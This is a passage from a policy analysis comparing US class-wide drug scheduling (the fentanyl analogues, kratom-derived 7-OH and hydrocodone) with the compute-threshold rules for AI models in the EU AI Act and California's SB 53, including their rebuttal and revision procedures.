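4. a different aromatic ring in place of the aniline ring, with or without additions;
5. a different acyl group in place of the propionyl group, a short chain containing three carbon atoms.

The class covers some changes to fentanyl's phenethyl group but not others. Adding a fluorine atom to the group's ring produces a molecule that falls in the class under the second change. Shortening the group's chain from two carbon atoms to one produces benzylfentanyl, which is not covered by any of the five changes and was still unscheduled in 2025.

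In that case, the definition excludes an inactive molecule. But it depends on structure alone, and small structural differences can matter a great deal. GAO gives the example of para-fluorofentanyl and ortho-fluorofentanyl, which differ only in the position of one fluorine atom but may differ in potency. The standard laboratory instrument can't always distinguish them, which is a practical argument for banning the whole family.

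Congress had written a narrower class rule in 2012, for synthetic drugs that mimic cannabis. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) lists it among the few cases where Congress did the scheduling itself. The rule covers a substance only if it has one of several listed structures and laboratory tests show that it activates a particular cannabis receptor. A similar rule for fentanyl would have excluded inactive molecules, but each new substance would have had to be tested before anyone could be prosecuted for it.

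### How little of the class anyone has tested

The Congressional Research Service says the fentanyl class contains thousands of chemicals and that the effects of many are unknown. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) puts the number at up to 24 million, of which the government had reviewed 46, or about one in 500,000 at that upper limit. The estimates can differ so much because most of these molecules exist only on paper, and the total depends on how many combinations of the five changes one counts.

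Those 46 are probably not typical either. Agencies have the most reason to test what police seize, and dealers have little reason to sell inactive substances, so the untested molecules may well include a larger share of harmless ones.

The Biden administration expected some members of the class to prove less dangerous. It proposed scheduling the class permanently but creating a faster way to move out any member that turned out not to need such strict control. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) discussed the proposal that December. Some members might even be useful. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses by occupying opioid receptors without activating them, and a fentanyl relative that did the same could be a medicine.

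### Seven years of a two-year order

DEA never started the process of making the class order permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) gives the likely reason: DEA could not make the required findings for thousands of unstudied chemicals. FDA did not produce an eight-factor analysis of the class, and a health official quoted by *Filter* said nobody had asked it to.

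Congress can schedule drugs without findings. On 6 February 2020, with the order about to expire, it extended the ban to May 2021 and commissioned a study, which GAO published as *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). Congress then extended the ban several more times, most recently to 30 September 2025. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act put the class in Schedule I permanently. The Act also made registration easier for some Schedule I research and set a ten-year minimum sentence for trafficking 100 grams or more of a mixture containing a member of the class. It did not include the Biden administration's proposal for a faster way to remove substances from Schedule I.

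### Did the class ban work?

Supporters of the ban expected it to deter chemists and save time. If every likely variant is already illegal, a trafficker gains nothing by inventing another, and police can act before a new molecule kills people. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice reform group, called the original order an understandable response to designer opioids. It thought that letting the order lapse would give up any deterrent effect, but that extending it unchanged could lead to unjust prosecutions and hold back research.

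More than 100 civil rights groups objected, mainly because the ban exposed more people to mandatory minimum sentences. Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) warned of more pretrial detention and wider racial disparities in prison. The breadth of the class strengthens this objection, since a person could in principle receive a long sentence over a substance that nobody has shown to be harmful. Because the class is so broad, a scientist looking for the useful molecules in it also needs a Schedule I registration to study any of them.

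The sentencing figures in Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* suggest that courts rarely saw these substances at first:

| People sentenced for trafficking | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl | 895 | 1,023 | 3,639 |
| All fentanyl analogues | 126 | 122 | 348 |
| Members of the 2018 class | 2 | 1 | Not available |

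Both sides can cite the bottom row. The ban may have deterred chemists so well that few variants were left to prosecute, or traffickers may have had enough ordinary fentanyl that they didn't need variants. Several cases were also still awaiting sentencing. The later rise in analogue cases counts against the first explanation, but that total also includes analogues that DEA had listed by name.

The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank critical of the order, said it had reduced neither deaths from synthetic opioids nor trafficking. Human Rights Watch (2021), another critic, reported that overdose rates involving synthetic opioids rose nearly 40% between June 2019 and May 2020, with the class ban in force. This is weak evidence against the ban, because the order did not affect ordinary fentanyl, which was already controlled. The more recent fall in overdose deaths, from over 100,000 a year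 between 2021 and 2023 to about 76,000 in the year to April 2025, is equally weak evidence for the ban.

The kinds of new opioids that appeared are more informative. In 2022, DEA temporarily scheduled seven nitazenes, a family of strong opioids unrelated to fentanyl. DEA (2025) added seven more in October 2025, and according to DEA records, the agency took emergency action on four opioids from a third family in August 2026. Chemists may have turned to these families because the whole fentanyl family was banned. If so, the class ban deterred new fentanyl variants, but much of the problem moved to other opioids. Nitazenes might also have appeared without the ban.

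### Kratom in 2016

Kratom is a tree native to Southeast Asia, where people have long chewed its leaves or brewed them as tea. Small doses act as a stimulant and larger ones as a sedative. The leaves contain mitragynine, their main active compound, and traces of 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH). Both act on the same receptors as morphine. According to the National Institute on Drug Abuse, 7-OH causes the slowed breathing that makes opioid overdoses deadly, but researchers have not found that the leaf or mitragynine does.

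At the end of August 2016, DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule both compounds. Because mitragynine is in the leaf, this would have made ordinary kratom a Schedule I drug within weeks. Users protested, members of Congress objected, and DEA received a great many comments. It withdrew the notice in October.

*The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* (Cara, 2026) reports that an estimated 1.7 million Americans took kratom in 2021, and many said it helped them manage pain or stay off stronger opioids. In a later study by University of Michigan researchers, about 53% of recent users reported a substance use disorder in the past year. Sean McCabe, the study's lead author, told Cara that proven medicines work much better against addiction than kratom. He may be right, but after a sudden ban, some users would probably have gone back to heroin or fentanyl instead of to a clinic.

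### Concentrated 7-OH and its synthetic relatives

Over the next decade, manufacturers learned to make 7-OH from mitragynine and sold it as tablets, gummies and drinks in petrol stations and smoke shops. FDA sent warning letters to seven companies in June 2025, and HHS recommended scheduling some of the products a month later.

At that point the evidence came mainly from animals and laboratory tests. The law firm Venable's *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025) argued that such evidence could not establish an imminent hazard. DEA had previously waited for clusters of deaths or surges in emergency visits. Reports of deaths soon followed, including at least six in Los Angeles that autumn. By October 2026 FDA had received 169 reports of harm involving 7-OH since 2023, 21 of which involved deaths, though 7-OH was not necessarily the sole cause.

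DEA (2026) announced two emergency measures on 1 July 2026, one for 7-OH above a set concentration and one for three more potent relatives: mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15 and MGM-16. The order on the relatives took effect on 26 August and runs for two years.

Mitragynine pseudoindoxyl and MGM-15 were already in shops, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) acknowledged in the order that it had no evidence of MGM-16 on the kratom market. It relied on MGM-16's strength, its similar structure, signs that some people wanted to abuse it, and one website that had listed it for future sale. *DEA targets synthetic kratom-related products mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16* (Malkin, 2026) reports that DEA cited data showing MGM-15 and MGM-16 to be about 50 to 240 times as potent as morphine. DEA had explained in July that leaving MGM-16 out would create a loophole. This applies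 the reasoning behind the fentanyl class to a single molecule, with the important difference that researchers had studied MGM-16 in animals.

DEA also checked the three compounds against its own five-part test for medical use and HHS's two-part test, though the law did not require it to. The compounds failed both, as any new drug would. The title of a Filter article, *Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria*, implies as much. A compound that first appeared in shops in 2024 has had no time to acquire an accepted medical use.

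The limit for 7-OH was harder to settle. DEA first proposed 0.05% by weight for the leaf, and either 0.05% or one milligram "in the article" for processed products. Malkin, a lawyer, pointed out that DEA had not defined "article". A bottle of thirty tablets with half a milligram each would meet the one-milligram limit if the article is the tablet, but not if it is the bottle. HHS asked the public what concentration amounted to an imminent hazard, which suggests that the government was unsure where to set the limit.

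In October, DEA published revised notices meant to separate plant products with natural traces from concentrates, according to *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026). DEA moved mitragynine pseudoindoxyl into the group with a limit. The August order had treated it as a synthetic and banned it in any amount. HHS now said that ordinary kratom could contain traces of it, so that order had risked banning the leaf by accident.

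HHS (2026) announced the resulting orders on 5 December. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the order on 7-OH and mitragynine pseudoindoxyl takes effect on 9 December. It covers any product with more than one milligram of the two compounds combined per gram of solid or millilitre of liquid, which is twice the concentration DEA proposed in July. It also covers any product with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as the two compounds combined.

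The ratio stops manufacturers from avoiding control by diluting 7-OH. A manufacturer could dissolve 15 milligrams of 7-OH in half a litre of juice and stay far below the concentration limit, but the drink would also need at least 1,500 milligrams of mitragynine to meet the ratio.

The same ratio could catch some natural leaf. EconoTimes puts 7-OH at generally under 2% of the leaf's alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes mitragynine. If 7-OH made up exactly 2%, mitragynine could make up at most 98%, so the ratio of mitragynine to 7-OH would be at most 49. Leaf passes only if 7-OH is below about 1% of its alkaloids, so ordinary kratom is protected only if its traces of 7-OH are as small as DEA believes.

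The American Kratom Association, which fought earlier attempts to control the leaf, supports scheduling the synthetics. Its position is reasonable on safety grounds, but leaf sellers also gain when the government removes a competing product. Senator Ron Wyden has opened an inquiry into whether the industry's financial ties to members of the Trump administration influenced policy, according to *Senator's inquiry questions kratom industry's influence on Trump administration* (Adrien, 2026).

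### Why one ban became permanent and the other did not

Kratom had more than a million users, shops that sold it openly and a trade association, and they knew at once what they stood to lose from the 2016 notice. The fentanyl class had no lawful market. Controlling it could harm future defendants and scientists who might one day want to study molecules that did not yet exist, but few of them could have known in 2018 that they would be affected.

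The two bans were also at different stages when they met opposition. DEA only had to withdraw a notice before signing an order to reverse itself on kratom. Congress took up the fentanyl class when the ban was already in force and about to expire. Members who let it lapse risked blame for the next death from a new variant, while extending it again had almost no downside for them. A deadline had ended the mistake over benzylfentanyl, but this one led to renewal because Congress, unlike DEA, could extend the ban without producing evidence.

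The size of the class also helped protect the control from challenge. Opponents could no more show that thousands of molecules were safe than DEA could show that they were dangerous, and proof that one is inactive is not evidence about the rest. With two named compounds, people could at least argue about the evidence.

If DEA had not retreated on kratom, and its 2016 order had taken effect and become permanent, 7-OH tablets would have been illegal before anyone sold them widely, and some of the people who died after taking them might be alive. But the order would also have criminalised everyone who drank kratom tea. The 2026 limits separate tea drinkers from tablet users far better, though DEA took ten years to set them. The agency now has until 2028, or 2029 with extensions, to make permanent findings for four compounds, something it never attempted for the fentanyl class.

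## The EU and California: compute thresholds and the right to contest them

A molecule in the fentanyl class is a Schedule I drug whether or not anyone has tested it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, similarly presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP needs extra controls, though the company that trained it can try to show that the presumption is wrong. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and has no procedure for contesting it.

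### How a model enters the EU's top class

The AI Act calls its top class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it exceeds the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

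The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this level will change as models improve. A model that meets the definition this year might not meet it in three years, even if it could still do as much harm. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

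When a model enters the class, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore arrive before the model exists. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the provider.

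When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission wants evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Usually the provider must show that the model is not among the most advanced, using test results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, which providers of models in this class are already required to do.

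Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must give reasons. The provider must carry out all the extra duties while it contests the classification. If it wins, it is free of those duties from the day it is told of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

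It is unclear whether any provider has tried this. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, subject to trade secrets, but not the arguments it receives or its reasons for accepting them. If a rebuttal succeeded, the only public sign might be the model's absence from the list, whereas DEA published its reasons for refusing to reschedule marijuana.

### Designation, alerts and reassessment

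The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data;
3. the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
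4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
5. results on tests of capability, including how independently the model can act and which tools it can use;
6. its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
7. the number of registered end users.

Like DEA's eight factors, the criteria have no weights. They also leave out benefit, so a provider can't avoid designation by showing that its model is useful. The sixth and seventh criteria have no close counterpart in most company frameworks, because they measure how widely people use a model rather than what it can do.

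The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. It recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment in June 2026. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the top class, according to *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition. The panel must give facts and reasons, and the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of its members to support the alert. The Commission can then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

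A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

This right covers only models that the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A provider whose model entered the class by crossing 10²⁵ FLOP has one chance to object, at notification, when the model may still be only a plan. Article 52 gives it no right to a reassessment if the finished model is less capable than expected or the most advanced models move well ahead of it. This seems backwards, because the Commission has examined a designated model individually, and its decision is less likely to be wrong than a presumption based on one number.

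| Step | Who can start it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The provider, which is obliged to | Two weeks |
| Rebuttal of the presumption | The provider | Only with the notification |
| Designation | The Commission | Annex XIII criteria, or a failure to notify |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | The Commission need not act on it |
| Reassessment | The provider of a designated model | New reasons, after six months |

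Nobody else appears in the table. A university researcher, competitor or victim who thinks a model below the threshold is dangerous has no right to have it classified. Businesses that build products on a model can complain that its provider has broken the Act, which might expose a failure to notify. Anyone else can only ask the Commission or the panel to act. US drug law is more open, since any interested party can petition DEA to tighten or loosen a drug's scheduling.

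### A model on each side of the line

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, also appears in the Commission's guidelines. Suppose that a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (the models in this example are invented). The estimate is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

so the company must notify the Commission. A rival then finds a better way to filter its training data and needs only 7 trillion tokens to make a model of the same size that performs equally well:

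6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rival is below the threshold and has nothing to notify, although its model could do exactly the same harm.

The rival may have used a lot of computing power to discover its method, but that does not count. The Commission lets providers leave out safety testing and experiments whose only contribution was what staff learned from them. Both exclusions are sensible. Counting safety tests, for example, would give companies a reason to run fewer of them. But a more efficient method then lowers a model's total, while the computing power used to find it is left out.

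Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, widens the gap. Suppose the stronger model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a company uses its outputs to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That training takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company must add the compute used to generate any private training data, including discarded samples, but not the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the stronger model. If one company made both models, the Commission might treat the smaller as a later stage of the larger, because it counts a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model. That would be harder to do if a different company made the smaller model.

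The Commission also accepts compute estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵, the same as the first model in the example. The count covers only training, so it doesn't reflect any ability a model gains by reasoning for longer when someone uses it.

A compute threshold can also capture mediocre models, because a company that trains a large model badly can still cross 10²⁵ FLOP. The rebuttal procedure works well for that company, which has the evidence and a reason to present it, but a rival whose efficient model falls below the threshold has no reason to volunteer evidence of what its model can do.

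### How each law changes its threshold

The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

The EU AI Act does not specify whether its compute threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let companies reach a given level of danger with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the systemic-risk class is meant for the most advanced models, and companies keep increasing the compute they put into those, which is a reason to raise it. The choice depends on whether the law is supposed to control a level of danger or the leading models of the day. The Commission's reading of "most advanced" points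 towards the leading models. If it raised the threshold on that basis, some models would leave the class without having become any safer. That might be acceptable if equally capable models were already widely available, since controlling one more would achieve little. But falling behind the leading models would be a poor reason to stop monitoring a model that could still help someone make a weapon.

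An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, at first took the other approach. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recounts how it changed. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any other model likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model did in 2024. This tied the law to a fixed level of ability. If better methods halved the compute needed every year, to take a round number, a model trained in 2027 would reach that level with

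10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and the bill would still have covered it. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The original clause would have stopped the law from covering too few models as methods improved. The replacement guarded against covering too many as computing got cheaper. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

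The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, so that "frontier model" keeps referring to models at the frontier. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while most capability tests do badly on at least the first. The department can still recommend a capability test, but the criteria make that unlikely.

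The department can only recommend changes, which take effect if the legislature adopts them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, and in the same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

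Leaving changes to the legislature makes it harder for an agency to expand the law quietly, but it also keeps an outdated threshold in force until a majority finds time to change it.

### Has either threshold moved?

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold was still in the Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, after that year's package of amendments. The European Commission has said it could adjust the number or add other thresholds. Its research centre published six studies in October 2025 on how the Act treats general-purpose AI models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The studies covered subjects including the compute thresholds and the use of a model's reach as a criterion, the topic of *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025). Such studies could inform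 a revision, but they are not a proposal for one.

The Commission has moved a less important threshold, the amount of compute it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. General-purpose status brings lighter duties, such as documentation. In the spring of 2025 the Commission proposed 10²² FLOP, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), and in July it settled on 10²³. It explained that academics and non-profit groups had trained several of the models behind the lower figure only for research, so those models were poor examples of what the Act was meant to cover. The tenfold increase took about three months and was easy partly because the figure is in guidelines and no company had yet organised its compliance around it.

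Before California's bill passed, legislators raised the revenue figure that defines a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The National Law Review's guide to the law still gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### The same shortcut for molecules and models

The DEA and the EU both used a proxy for danger because new molecules and new models can appear faster than an authority can test them. Both proxies cover some harmless items and miss some dangerous ones.

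The EU gives the affected company a way to get its model out of the class. Congress gave fentanyl researchers nothing comparable when it made the class ban permanent. Such a process is also more practical for AI, because a provider has one model to test and good reason to pay for the testing, while most molecules in the fentanyl class have no owner or anyone else with a stake in proving them safe.

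A wrong classification is far more serious under the fentanyl rule. Someone convicted of trafficking an inactive molecule could face a ten-year minimum sentence, while a provider with a harmless model has to test it and file reports. Yet the defendant has a weaker right to contest the classification than the provider does.

California's law also gives developers no way to contest their classification, but it requires less of them than the EU's. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If its revenue was also above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Because these duties are light, a hearing on every disputed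 model might cost more than complying. That would change if legislators attached stricter duties to the same threshold.

### Compute, capability or the developer

Regulators with few staff have good reasons to keep using compute thresholds. When the EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size couldn't examine every general-purpose model on sale in Europe, but it can read notifications and check the arithmetic. Compute is also known before training starts and is hard to fake. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as more closely correlated with performance, and harder to manipulate, than other technical measures such as the number of parameters.

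According to the same paper, the main weakness of a compute-based definition is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk legislators care about. A company near the threshold also has a reason to look for methods that keep it just below, much as chemists had a reason to alter fentanyl before the class ban.

A definition based on capability removes one of the two steps. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used such a definition, covering models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. But applying a capability definition depends on testing, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that outside evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first. Until officials could write something more detailed, the executive order relied on compute thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ for those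 trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold for biology shows that regulators can make compute thresholds more precise by considering a model's training data, without testing the model.

The third option is to regulate the developer, which SB 53 does in part through its revenue test. Many practices that matter for safety apply to a whole company rather than a single model, including how it protects its systems and who can stop a release. A company-level rule also covers a large developer's efficient models, unless it also requires each model to cross a compute threshold, as SB 53 does. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties. The legislature conceded in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and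 that it might then have to legislate again.

A compute threshold works best when it triggers a review of a model and test results determine the outcome. The EU's procedure comes close to this for models above the threshold, because a provider can use test results to contest its model's classification. The Commission can also use test results to classify a model below the threshold the same way, but someone has to notice the model first. The provider has no duty to report it, and if an outsider does, the Commission doesn't have to respond.

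## Hydrocodone, 1999 to 2014: tightening control of a widely used medicine

The marijuana petitioners wanted looser control, but in 1999 a petitioner asked DEA to tighten control of painkillers containing hydrocodone, an opioid. Drug companies sold hydrocodone almost entirely in combination products such as Vicodin, which also contains acetaminophen (paracetamol). DEA moved these products from Schedule III to Schedule II in October 2014, fifteen years after the petition.

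### An exception that covered the whole market

Hydrocodone itself had been in Schedule II from the start, but Congress put weaker preparations in Schedule III. These included tablets with no more than 15 milligrams of hydrocodone and a useful amount of a non-narcotic medicine.

The exception for combination products came to cover nearly all hydrocodone on sale. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's final rule, Zohydro ER, the first Schedule II hydrocodone product in recent years, reached the market in March 2014. By then hydrocodone was the most frequently prescribed opioid in the country, with nearly 137 million prescriptions for combination products in 2013, all under the looser rules.

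### Two answers from HHS

DEA asked HHS for an evaluation in 2004, and HHS recommended in 2008 that the products stay in Schedule III. In 2009 DEA sent HHS more data and asked it to reconsider. DEA could have ended the matter after the 2008 recommendation, as it did with marijuana petitions when HHS recommended against them.

HHS had still not answered when Congress passed a law in July 2012 requiring FDA to hold a public meeting on the question. Lachman Consultants' *Hydrocodone Combination Products a Step Closer to Schedule II* (2014) describes this as a compromise. FDA's advisory committee on drug safety met in January 2013 and voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II. According to Pink Sheet's *Industry Has 45 Days To Implement DEA's Rescheduling Of Hydrocodone Combo Products*, the majority thought the products had about the same potential for abuse as drugs already in Schedule II. HHS changed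 its recommendation that December, and DEA proposed the move in February 2014.

Nobody requested a hearing, but DEA received 573 comments, 52% in favour and 41% against. Supporters pointed out that hydrocodone acts on the body the same way as oxycodone and morphine, both in Schedule II. They also expected ending refills to leave fewer spare pills in family medicine cabinets. Opponents said that patients with genuine prescriptions did not abuse the products and would have to see a doctor every time they ran out. Some worried about nursing homes, and others thought abuse would continue anyway or wanted DEA to try milder measures first.

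Opposition to the rule was strongest among the people it would affect most directly. Of the commenters who identified themselves as users of the drug, 91% opposed it, as did 60% of pharmacists and pharmacy students, while 74% of commenters from the general public supported it. Only 35 users commented, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of what patients as a whole thought.

### What changed between 2008 and 2013

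People were taking more hydrocodone, although its chemistry had not changed. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) report in *Competitive Effects of Federal and State Opioid Restrictions* that annual prescriptions for the combination products rose from 124.1 million to 136.7 million between 2008 and 2013. Misuse of these products led to 97,183 emergency visits in 2011. HHS cited the rising trends, the committee's vote and the public comments. DEA added evidence from drug-use surveys, poison centres, addiction clinics and records of deaths.

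The choice of comparison drug also mattered. FDA rejected codeine and found no other suitable Schedule III opioid to compare with hydrocodone, so it used oxycodone products from Schedule II. DEA concluded that people abused the two at largely similar rates. The comparison was reasonable because a drug as prone to abuse as oxycodone does not qualify for Schedule III.

Political pressure had also grown. Congress had forced the public meeting, and three senators wrote in support of the proposed rule. The published reasons don't show how much difference the new data would have made without that pressure.

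### Why mass medical use counted on both sides

The best argument against tightening control of hydrocodone was the number of patients, since even a small inconvenience adds up over 137 million prescriptions. But once a drug has an accepted medical use, officials have no obvious place under the CSA to weigh that inconvenience. The 2012 law partly filled this gap by requiring HHS to seek views on the products' benefits and on the likely effects of stricter control.

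The same volume produced much of the evidence of harm. More prescriptions mean more pills to steal, sell or take in excess, so a common drug can cause more emergencies than a rare one even if each prescription is no more dangerous. Tramadol, another opioid painkiller, makes a useful comparison because DEA put it in Schedule IV in August 2014, seven weeks before the hydrocodone rule took effect. Its misuse led to 21,649 emergency visits in 2011, less than a quarter of hydrocodone's total. Annual tramadol prescriptions grew from 23.3 million to 44 million between 2008 and 2013. If the 2011 figures for both drugs lay within their 2008–2013 ranges, the rates were

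- hydrocodone: 97,183 visits ÷ 124.1 to 136.7 million prescriptions ≈ 0.7 to 0.8 per thousand;
- tramadol: 21,649 visits ÷ 23.3 to 44 million prescriptions ≈ 0.5 to 0.9 per thousand.

On this one measure, two drugs that ended up two schedules apart look about equally risky per prescription. The calculation leaves out the size of each prescription and how serious the emergencies were, so it doesn't prove that either drug is in the wrong schedule. But it shows that how risky a drug looks depends on whether officials count total harm or harm per use. The eight factors support both ways of counting, since they include a drug's relative potential for abuse and how widespread the abuse is.

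### What patients, doctors and pharmacies had to do differently

The move from Schedule III ended refills, so each new supply of up to 90 days needed a new prescription and often another doctor's visit.

Pharmacies and their suppliers had 45 days to adopt Schedule II procedures for a product they handled constantly, although the industry had asked for more time. *U.S. Pharmacist Opinions Regarding the Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*, a pilot survey of 56 pharmacists, found that more than three-quarters reported a heavier workload.

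### The fall in prescriptions

Christopher Jones of HHS and two colleagues used a large national pharmacy database to compare the year after the rule with the year before it. Walley (2016), in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*, reports that they found prescriptions for the products fell by 22% and tablets by 16%. According to The Hospitalist, that was 26.3 million fewer prescriptions and 1.1 billion fewer tablets, and the loss of refills accounted for 74% of the drop in prescriptions. Because tablets fell less than prescriptions, the average number of tablets per prescription rose by about 8% (0.84 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.08). Some doctors may have prescribed more at a time to save their patients a visit, which would work against the hope of fewer leftover pills.

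A comparison of two years can't separate the rule's effect from a decline that had already begun. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* handles this better by fitting a trend to the period before the rule and looking for a break. Hydrocodone use among the breast cancer patients was already falling. It dropped sharply when the rule took effect, then kept falling at about the earlier rate.

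Gupta and colleagues used a narrower window, comparing weekly insurance claims from the five weeks before the rule with those from the five weeks after. They reasoned that slow trends would hardly matter over so short a time. The number of hydrocodone patients and prescriptions fell by 10 to 13%. The days of treatment supplied through refills fell by 71%, compared with 6% for first prescriptions. A sudden drop concentrated in refills, which the rule banned, is strong evidence that the rule caused it. However, the method can't show whether the effect lasted.

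Comparing states reveals little about the effect of moving hydrocodone to Schedule II. Only New York made the change early, in February 2013, and it began controlling tramadol at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

### Did patients switch to other opioids?

Use of other opioids rose after hydrocodone moved to Schedule II. Tramadol prescribing had dipped when DEA first scheduled that drug in August 2014, but the amount dispensed rose by about 4% when DEA rescheduled hydrocodone seven weeks later, which cancelled the dip. Annual figures would have hidden both changes. The number of patients taking other Schedule II opioids also rose, by about 7%.

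The study by Gupta and colleagues was too imprecise to support their conclusion that other opioids made up for the whole fall in hydrocodone. They based it on finding no statistically detectable change in the total opioids each prescriber's patients received, measured in morphine equivalents, a common scale of strength. That total averaged about 110 units a week, with a margin of error of nearly 5 units either way, and hydrocodone fell by only 1.2 units. The study therefore could not have detected a fall in the total even if nobody had switched to other opioids. It did detect increases in tramadol and other opioids from Schedules III and IV, which together replaced about 70% of the lost hydrocodone, though that figure is also imprecise.

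Other studies also found substitution, but in differing amounts. Harrison and Walsh (2019), in *The effect of a more strict 2014 DEA schedule designation for hydrocodone*, found that total opioid prescriptions were about unchanged because tramadol replaced hydrocodone. Jones and his colleagues found only a 4.9% rise in prescriptions for other combination opioids, far too little to offset the fall in hydrocodone prescriptions, but they did not count opioids sold without a second painkiller. The breast cancer study that tracked trends found only a brief rise in other opioids.

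### Pain and overdoses

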